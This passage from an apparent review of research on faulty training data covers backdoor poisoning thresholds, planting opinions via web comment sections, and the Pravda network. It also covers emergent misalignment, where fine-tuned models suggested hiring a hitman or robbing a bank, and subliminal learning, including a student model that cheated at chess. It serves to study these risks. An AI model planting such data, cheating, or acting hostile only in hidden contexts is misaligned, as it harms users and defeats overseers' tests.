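The attack needed far more than 250 documents. All five runs with 250 ended with a success rate of zero. The table gives more results for the less effective trigger. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models in the table trained on 15 and 40 billion tokens respectively, and the largest trained on 100 billion.

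| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested with this trigger |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 20.0% |

The three results for 50,000 documents differ by a factor of up to 35 and follow no clear order by size. They would be similar if the number of documents alone determined success. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference, but the table shows no sign of a constant threshold.

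Hu and colleagues tested a different behaviour from the 250-document study and measured it after post-training, so their result is not a failed replication. It does suggest that the number of documents needed depends on what the model must learn and how much training follows. Souly and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which a backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

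### Planted opinions

Someone who wants to influence public opinion does not need a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how much planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, could reach a training set through public comment sections, and what it would do to a model.

#### From a comment to a training set

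To estimate the first quantity, they multiplied the chances of passing three steps. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted text, without posting anything on real websites. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases when software extracted the page's main text. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together these give

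0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Getting 250 planted documents into a corpus at that rate would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated tools.

The estimate may be too high, because the copies could not show which websites would block or delete automated comments. It also depends on a single filtering system, and other developers may filter more or less strictly. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on many websites, but they did not work because the pages Common Crawl saves do not include their content.

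The 0.13% figure is a share of pages. Because the planted texts averaged fewer than 40 words each, their share of tokens would usually be much smaller. The planted text also has to survive any later processing. Some developers have a language model rewrite scraped text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

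#### The effect on models

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens came from planted text. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the planted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so in 51% to 57% of cases. They then fine-tuned every model on clean conversations (instruction tuning) and measured again.

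The table shows the smallest and largest models. Each increase is relative to a clean model of the same size. The amounts of planted text are based on the researchers' ratio of roughly 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
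| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, the same share of planted text had a much larger effect on the larger model when the share was small. But the larger model also saw twenty times as much planted text. Across the six results, the effect rises steadily with the number of planted tokens, from 3.0 to 19.0 points, and levels off above a few million tokens. The three model sizes in between fit the same pattern closely. The amount of planted text predicts the effect better than its share does, even though no trigger was involved.

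This may be partly because the test questions had the same form as the planted text. In each experiment, that text came from only 40 short questions and answers, which the models saw many times. Ordinary web pages about Boeing and Airbus rarely take that form, so it may have worked somewhat like a trigger. Model size and the amount of text also grew together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

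Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At a planted share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its increase and the largest about 14%. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors. A likely reason is that instruction tuning uses ordinary questions, the kind that bring out a planted opinion, whereas training on clean conversations without the trigger does little to remove a backdoor. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the contrast needs a direct test.

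### Planted facts

Planting a false fact seems to take more documents than planting a gibberish backdoor, at least when researchers add the fact after pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically began to treat a false claim as true after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and that less plausible claims needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on documents about 40 false facts. The model accepted the false facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500.

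This may be because these models had already read a lot of text that contradicted the claims. When a model has no earlier knowledge, how often the training text makes an association clearly influences the model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of fictional people. Changing only how often the training text linked each person to a particular keyword changed which person the model later preferred as an answer.

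Planted errors are also coordinated, unlike honest ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if half the answers in a corpus are correct and the other half are spread evenly over N different errors, a model that reproduces those frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With five different errors, the correct answer is five times as likely as any of them. Someone who plants the same error in every document removes this advantage.

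### When the number matters and when the share does

These experiments measure different things, but one explanation fits most of them. The effect of planted data depends on its share of the training examples that are relevant to the same input. For general degradation, nearly the whole corpus is relevant. For a disputed claim, the relevant examples are the text about that claim, which can be a very small part of the corpus. For a backdoor with a unique trigger, the planted documents are the only relevant examples, so their share is already 100% and only their number matters.

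Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. With 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 added to the training set, that figure rose to 60.5%.

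The clean images showed the network which feature to use. At first, every 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could not tell whether the label belonged to the shape or to the patch. The correctly labelled images ruled out the shape. Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a regression:

planted behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

Task and trigger both equal 1 in every planted example, so any values with a + b = 1 fit those examples equally well. Clean examples of the same task have a trigger value of 0 and no planted behaviour, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1.

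The same thing happened with a language model. Fine-tuning on 5,000 planted examples alone had no effect, but after the researchers added 100,000 similar clean ones, the planted behaviour appeared in 72% of answers to prompts with the trigger. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were planted and was absent at 0% and 100%. Clean data on unrelated subjects weakened the effect, and too few planted examples had no effect however much clean data there was.

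This is consistent with the finding that extra clean data made little difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Their fine-tuning sets always contained as many refused harmful requests as planted ones, so the model already had examples of the contrast. A pretraining corpus likewise contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger.

Planted text that makes up a tiny share of a whole corpus can make up a much larger share of its text on one topic. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of a standard training corpus with false medical articles written by a language model. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the trained model's output by 4.8%. The planted share of text about vaccines must have been much higher than 0.001%,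 since most of the corpus was not about vaccines. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks. But these were research models with a few billion parameters. The researchers also put the articles directly into the corpus, so the experiment does not show how many would have passed a developer's filters.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but seem to have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems.

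In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. The prompts covered 15 false claims that the network had spread, and included neutral questions, leading questions and requests to write disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's articles as sources.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion after testing four chatbots. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and about 8% referred to Pravda websites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. These references came mostly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. If only the Pravda network has covered a claim, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find Pravda websites. Researchers call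 this lack of reliable search results a "data void".

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote and included prompts designed to draw out false answers. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how often ordinary users see such claims.

Neither audit shows that the network changed what a model learned in training, because a chatbot with web search can repeat articles published after its training ended. To tell whether a claim came from training or search, researchers could ask the same model the same questions with search switched off, or look for the articles in its training data. The remedy also differs, since a developer can block a website from search results immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that site.

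The evidence for state media is more direct. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training corpus. Training an open model further on such text made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. This difference could have other causes, such as the general mix of views in Chinese text, but the training experiment shows that propaganda can have this effect. Governments produced much of this material to influence people, but it can change a model even if nobody planted it for that purpose.

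### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly poison data to discourage companies from using work without permission or to slow AI development. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement whose members hope to make future models less useful by filling the web with misleading material.

Nightshade, a tool built by Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead a model trained on them. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen word, and that the damage spread to related words. They explain that even a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures contains relatively few of any single concept, so an artist has to counteract only those few. These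 were the developers' own tests, and the result may not hold for companies that filter their images or train differently.

Poison Fountain, a project with a broader aim that The Register reported on in January 2026, asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to flawed material, including code with subtle errors. The 250-document result reportedly encouraged its organisers, but that result concerns a single behaviour tied to a unique trigger. A model trained on varied coding mistakes also learns from all the correct code in the corpus, so the effect of the mistakes should depend on their share, and a few hundred documents would make almost no difference to a large model.

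TechRadar also notes that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes a commercial chatbot hard to poison. Models for hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. Planted errors that have little effect on a large general model could make up a larger share of these datasets and harm people outside the dispute.

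## Can narrow or harmless-looking data change a model's behaviour in general?

In most of the poisoning experiments, the planted examples contained the behaviour or claim the attacker wanted the model to learn. But training can also change behaviour that appears in none of the examples, because each training step adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. The effect on those tasks depends largely on the starting model, so developers cannot work out a dataset's full effect just by reading it.

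### Hostile answers from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The answers contained code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. According to laSexta's news report *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. El País's *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave such answers 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment", where "misaligned" means behaving in harmful ways the developers did not intend.

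*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the hostile answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user implies malice.

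Later tests weakened this contrast. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, then added a note to the test questions about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero in both cases. The note had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

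### Features that act like a persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced misalignment, and they did so in every field. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, perhaps partly because the researchers counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

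To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers examined its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these activations down into 2.1 million features, each active on relatively few texts. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then tested their influence by adding or subtracting them while the model wrote. A "toxic persona" feature had the most influence. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

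A possible explanation is that the model already has features for imitating malicious characters, because pretraining text contains many kinds of characters. Training that strengthens such a feature would make bad code or bad advice more likely, but it would also change answers to other questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

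Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward score contains much less information than a written example, so they think the training probably drew on something the model already had.

Several studies from 2026 support parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four openly available models, including features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search does not prove that the stories created the features, because that would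 require comparing models pretrained with and without those stories.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies between questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted its scores afterwards. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the activations of separately fine-tuned models change in similar ways. It remains unclear whether the same components cause the misalignment in each model.

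### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then tested the models on general questions, first with no special instructions, as is standard, and also with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Standard test, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
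|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations had taught the models to behave well only in some contexts. In another experiment, a GPT-4o model in effect acquired a backdoor, though nobody had chosen a trigger for it. A fifth of its training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest consisted of safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

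Mixing in ordinary data can still help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half bad advice and half normal conversation. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The paper reports no test with cues from the training data, so the other five models may have had hidden misalignment like that in the table.

Researchers also disagree about how easily more training can undo the effect. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 helpful conversations brought GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers close to zero on the standard test, but the rate with the Python format was still 0.41%, about ten times as high. That rate is low, but it could matter for a model that answers millions of questions.

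*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that the effects of a dataset's form can be mistaken for the effects of its content. Its experiments also produced misalignment, and a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of this apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal change. These results do not refute Wang and colleagues' tests of individual features.

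### Traits passed on through numbers

A dataset can transmit a trait that it never mentions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on output that seems unrelated to that trait.

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 told to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue sequences of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model without the owl instructions, on these sequences. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through number sequences, even after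 the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

The student seems to pick up the trait from slight differences in which numbers the teacher tends to write and when, rather than from a hidden message that a careful reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the effect, as does paraphrasing when the data consist of text.

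#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers its loss on some task, such as preferring owls, and let Δ be the resulting change in its parameters. On number prompts, its outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out what happens when the student takes a step of size η to imitate those outputs. With squared error as the loss, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

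Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. Δ pointed in the direction that lowered the teacher's loss on owls, so the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For example, a model might have two parameters, u and v, both initially zero. Its preference for owls is u + v, and its output on a number prompt is 2u + v. The teacher raises both parameters to 1, so its number output becomes 3. A student that takes a step of size 0.1 towards this output changes its parameters to 0.6 and 0.3, which raises its own preference for owls from 0 to 0.9. If the student were a different model whose preference for owls is u − 3v, the same step would lower that preference by 0.3. Imitating the teacher's numbers pushes the student towards owls only if the parameters have the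 same role in the student as in the teacher.

This fits the experiments. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). Later work also suggests that transfer between model families is generally weak and unreliable.

The theorem covers only one small step, while real training involves thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with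 about 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

A teacher that only receives instructions to love owls has the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem does not directly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instructions act much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. In tests of 16 animals, if an animal's vector could not change the original model's preferences, the preference for that animal did not transfer to the student either.

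#### How much can pass this way?

*Beyond Owls* tested more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in text, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. They also trained a student on number sequences from a teacher steered to tamper with chess games in order to cheat. This student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from other teachers.

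*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related preferences as well as the teacher's own, and that a related trait can increase more than the one the teacher had.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found stricter limits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In their experiments on open models, each student trained on 10,000 sequences. The effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions were the same in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when they were absent in testing. The original rate was 8.9%.

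Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning in language models only with LoRA-style training. The effect appeared without LoRA in the digit network, but that network was tiny, and its student was trained on the teacher's exact output values instead of text. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear which of these results best describes GPT-4.1. Subliminal learning is real, but there is little evidence that it would survive ordinary large-scale training.

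### Short, popular posts

Data can also harm a model without a teacher or deliberate errors. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small models on posts from Twitter (now X), then gave them the same instruction tuning. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second, a language model classified each post as either high-quality or superficial and attention-seeking, and it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

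Training on the junk posts rather than the control posts lowered reasoning and long-text scores by more than 0.3 standard deviations, averaged over the four models. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original model | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Superficial posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
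| Using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Following harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |

The drop in reasoning grew steadily with the share of short, popular posts. When the researchers defined junk as superficial posts instead, replacing a fifth of those posts with high-quality ones removed the drop. In most of the wrong answers, the model had skipped its reasoning, as one might expect after training on short posts. Popularity also had an effect. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the junk group scored 16.6 points lower on the science questions, compared with 10 points lower when they selected by length alone.

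Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model with 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions.

The results for reasoning and long texts are the most convincing. The safety and personality results are harder to interpret because the control posts changed those scores too. Long, ignored posts accounted for about half of the rise in the psychopathy score, and high-quality posts made the model almost as willing to follow harmful requests as superficial ones did. The experiment also can't show everything the name "brain rot" suggests, because it used only about 1.2 million tokens of junk, all at the end of training, and four models are too few to estimate an average effect precisely. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter posts and the models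 they studied.

### Where the evidence is thin

Training on insecure code, number sequences or short posts changed models' behaviour on tasks that the data did not contain. In each case, the effect also depended on something that a reviewer would struggle to see in a single example, such as who asked for the code, which model wrote the numbers or how many people liked a post. But the experiments mostly used fine-tuning or brief continued training on concentrated data, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the same examples were scattered through a pretraining corpus. Much of the data was also artificial. When Wang and colleagues used naturally occurring human data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

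The reported rates also depend on the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used eight open questions in their work on insecure code, while Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour when misalignment is reported as a single rate, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately and comparing each model with one trained on similar but harmless data.

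Independent groups have reproduced both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, but several of the follow-up studies share authors with the original ones. Most of the experiments on commercial models used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. More recent tests used open models such as Qwen3.6, usually with LoRA. Developers of newer commercial models would need to repeat the experiments with their own training methods to know whether the same rates apply.

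## How do the effects on model behaviour differ?

Researchers usually study one kind of faulty data at a time, with their own models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds in one experiment and measured how quickly a model recovered on clean data. Developers who find a fault in their data also need to know which cases it affects, whether more data would dilute it and whether a larger model would be less affected.

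### Five faults in one image classifier

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network first made 30 passes through the correct data. It then made 10, 20, 30 or 50 passes through data with one of the five faults, followed by 20 more passes through the correct data. The researchers ran every combination five times. Four of the faults affected only pictures of automobiles, while self-labelling could affect any picture:

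- Fixed patch: every automobile picture had a slightly brighter square of 4 × 4 pixels in its lower right corner. The labels stayed correct.
- Random wrong labels: each automobile had a 50% chance of getting a wrong label.
- Corrupted inputs: the researchers added random noise to the automobile pictures.
- Prediction-dependent labels: each automobile had a 50% chance of getting a label that depended on the network's current prediction. If the prediction was right, the label became the wrong class that the network thought most likely. If the prediction was wrong, it became the label.
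- Self-labelling: after each pass, the network's own predictions replaced the labels of the 7.5% of pictures it was least sure about. These changes accumulated.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures of cars after 50 faulty passes. Recovery means reaching 95% of the accuracy from before the fault.

| Fault | Accuracy when clean training resumed | Average over the last 10 clean passes | Clean passes needed to recover |
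|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 73.1% | 89.1% | 1.0 |
| Random wrong labels | 92.7% | 91.5% | 1.0 |
| Corrupted inputs | 93.1% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| Prediction-dependent labels | 89.7% | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| Self-labelling | 91.9% | Not reported | 1.0 |

Longer exposure to a fault did not consistently slow recovery. The patch did the most damage, probably because the network learned to detect the patch instead of the car, and the test pictures had no patch. Random wrong labels did little harm, as the theory of uniform errors predicts. Half of the automobiles kept the right label, and if the other half were spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong class got only 5.6% of them all. Self-labelling eventually affected 70% of the pictures, but many of the network's own labels were presumably correct.

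Prediction-dependent labels should do more harm than random ones, because the errors favour the class that the network already finds most similar. Zhang and colleagues do report more harm in their main text, with average accuracy between 23% and 50% at the end of the faulty phase. The table uses figures from their appendix, which conflict with this range. The appendix measures accuracy "at the transition" to clean training, so its figures may already include some recovery. If so, the table understates both the damage and the speed of recovery. If the table is right, the network had almost no lost accuracy to recover after four of the five faults.

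The experiment also made recovery unusually easy because the clean phase supplied a correct version of every faulty example, which few developers could do for a deployed model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the patch and self-labelling tests on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and recovery took between 1 and 3.4 passes on average. They measured accuracy on only 50 pictures of sports cars, so those results are noisy.

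### Which cases the errors affect

Most kinds of faulty data affect some inputs much more than others. Skewed collection mainly harms groups missing from the data, and old data cause errors where the world has changed. Random labelling errors often leave yes-or-no decisions unchanged, but labelling errors that lean one way can reverse those decisions for much of a group. Feedback affects the cases that a model's decisions keep out of the data, such as applicants a bank never lends to.

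Training on model-written text tends to make a model lose rare details first. A planted opinion changes the model's answers about one subject, and a backdoor changes its behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger, but narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour on unrelated tasks.

Skewed collection can also cause errors on combinations of traits, even when each trait is common in the data. Zhang and colleagues selected real chest X-rays, without changing any diagnosis, so that every training image of an enlarged heart was taken with the beam passing from front to back and every normal image with the beam passing from back to front. The trained network was right on 98% of test images that followed this pattern but only 40% of the 53 that broke it. It had apparently learned to recognise the beam's direction. The perfect match between disease and direction was artificial, so the result shows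 how large the effect can be, but not how common it is in hospitals.

### Whether more data dilutes the fault

Adding more records does not help if they come from a skewed source, as Meng's identity shows, or if they predate a change in the world. Extra examples can overcome labelling errors that are random, but not errors that are one-sided. In the urn model of policing, each new record can add to the imbalance that produced it.

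Model-written and planted examples are usually mixed with good data, and how much adding more good data weakens their effect depends on the type of example. It helps only partly with model-written text, because even a small fixed share eventually stops the model from improving if the text's errors are consistent. Planted opinions weaken as the amount of other text on the same subject grows. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors with a unique trigger resist dilution, and clean examples of the same task can even strengthen these backdoors.

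### Whether a larger model resists the fault

Few experiments have isolated the effect of model size, and they give little reason to expect larger models to be safer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor with the more effective trigger succeeded more often in larger models, although results varied widely between runs. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more until their parameters outnumber the training examples. Hodel and West found that a larger single model degraded faster when trained on its own output.

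Graf and colleagues' results on planted opinions do not isolate the effect of model size. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code does not either, because the two models may differ in much more than size.

A more flexible model could help under covariate shift because it does not have to sacrifice accuracy on a small group to fit a large one. It still needs enough examples of the small group, and its flexibility is harmful when labels are wrong.

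### Whether clean training removes the fault

Zhang and colleagues also tested recovery in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, but multiplied the final answer by 1.25 whenever a problem mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. After 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell from 67% to 6% on these problems and from 77% to 70% on the others. Another 5,000 steps with correct answers restored about 96% of the accuracy lost on the affected problems. Recovery was no worse after long exposure to the wrong answers than after short exposure.

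This was probably an easy error to reverse. The faulty solutions kept the original reasoning and added a final step that scaled the answer, so the model may have needed to unlearn only that step. The experiment also used LoRA, so the result may not apply to a model that learned an error during pretraining.

Recovery was much less complete in some tests with a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned to hop from its own attempts, guided by a signal that showed whether each action had turned out better than expected. The researchers reversed this signal 70% of the time. After 250,000 steps of this faulty training, the robot had lost 89% of its score, and half a million clean steps restored 92% of the loss. After a million faulty steps, it had lost 98% of its score, and the same amount of clean training restored only 10% of the loss.

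The damage was similar in size in both cases, so its size does not explain the difference. Unlike the image classifier, the robot produces its own training data, so if it falls over immediately, it may collect little experience from which to relearn hopping. A second simulated robot also recovered less after longer exposure. When the signal was reversed less often, there was no consistent decline across the two robots.

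Clean training seems to work best when it includes the inputs on which the error appears. Zhang and colleagues found that evidence chosen to contradict a known error corrected it better than the same amount of general data, both in the patched-image task and in a simulated search for the best experiment. Choosing such evidence requires knowing what the error is. The earlier results fit this pattern. Ordinary conversations mostly removed planted opinions in larger models, but the effects of backdoors and narrow fine-tuning could persist in particular contexts.

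The table summarises these answers. "Not known" means that these studies do not test the question directly.

| Mechanism | Where do errors appear? | Does more data dilute it? | Does a larger model resist it? | Does clean training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed collection | Groups or combinations that the data lack | Not if it comes from the same source | Not known | Yes for the patched images; otherwise not known |
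| Ageing | Cases that have changed since collection | Not if it is equally old | Not known | Largely, when updates mix new text with old |
| Random wrong labels | Borderline cases, and decisions with a threshold other than 50% | Yes | Not known | Yes, in a small image test |
| One-sided or proxy labels | Groups with the most wrong answers | No | Not known | Yes, in the mathematics test |
| Feedback from decisions | Cases that the model rejects or neglects | No, and it can increase the skew | Not known | Not known for decisions about people |
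| Text written by models | Often rare facts and details first | Partly | No, and larger models can suffer more | Not known |
| Planted opinions | Questions about the chosen subject | Yes, if it covers the same subject | Not known | Mostly, in the larger models of one study |
| Backdoors | Inputs with the trigger | Hardly | No | Often slowly, unless it opposes the planted behaviour |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Unrelated tasks | Ordinary data can hide it without removing it | Not known | Mostly, but some can remain in particular contexts |

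### When faults combine

#### Skewed selection inside a loop

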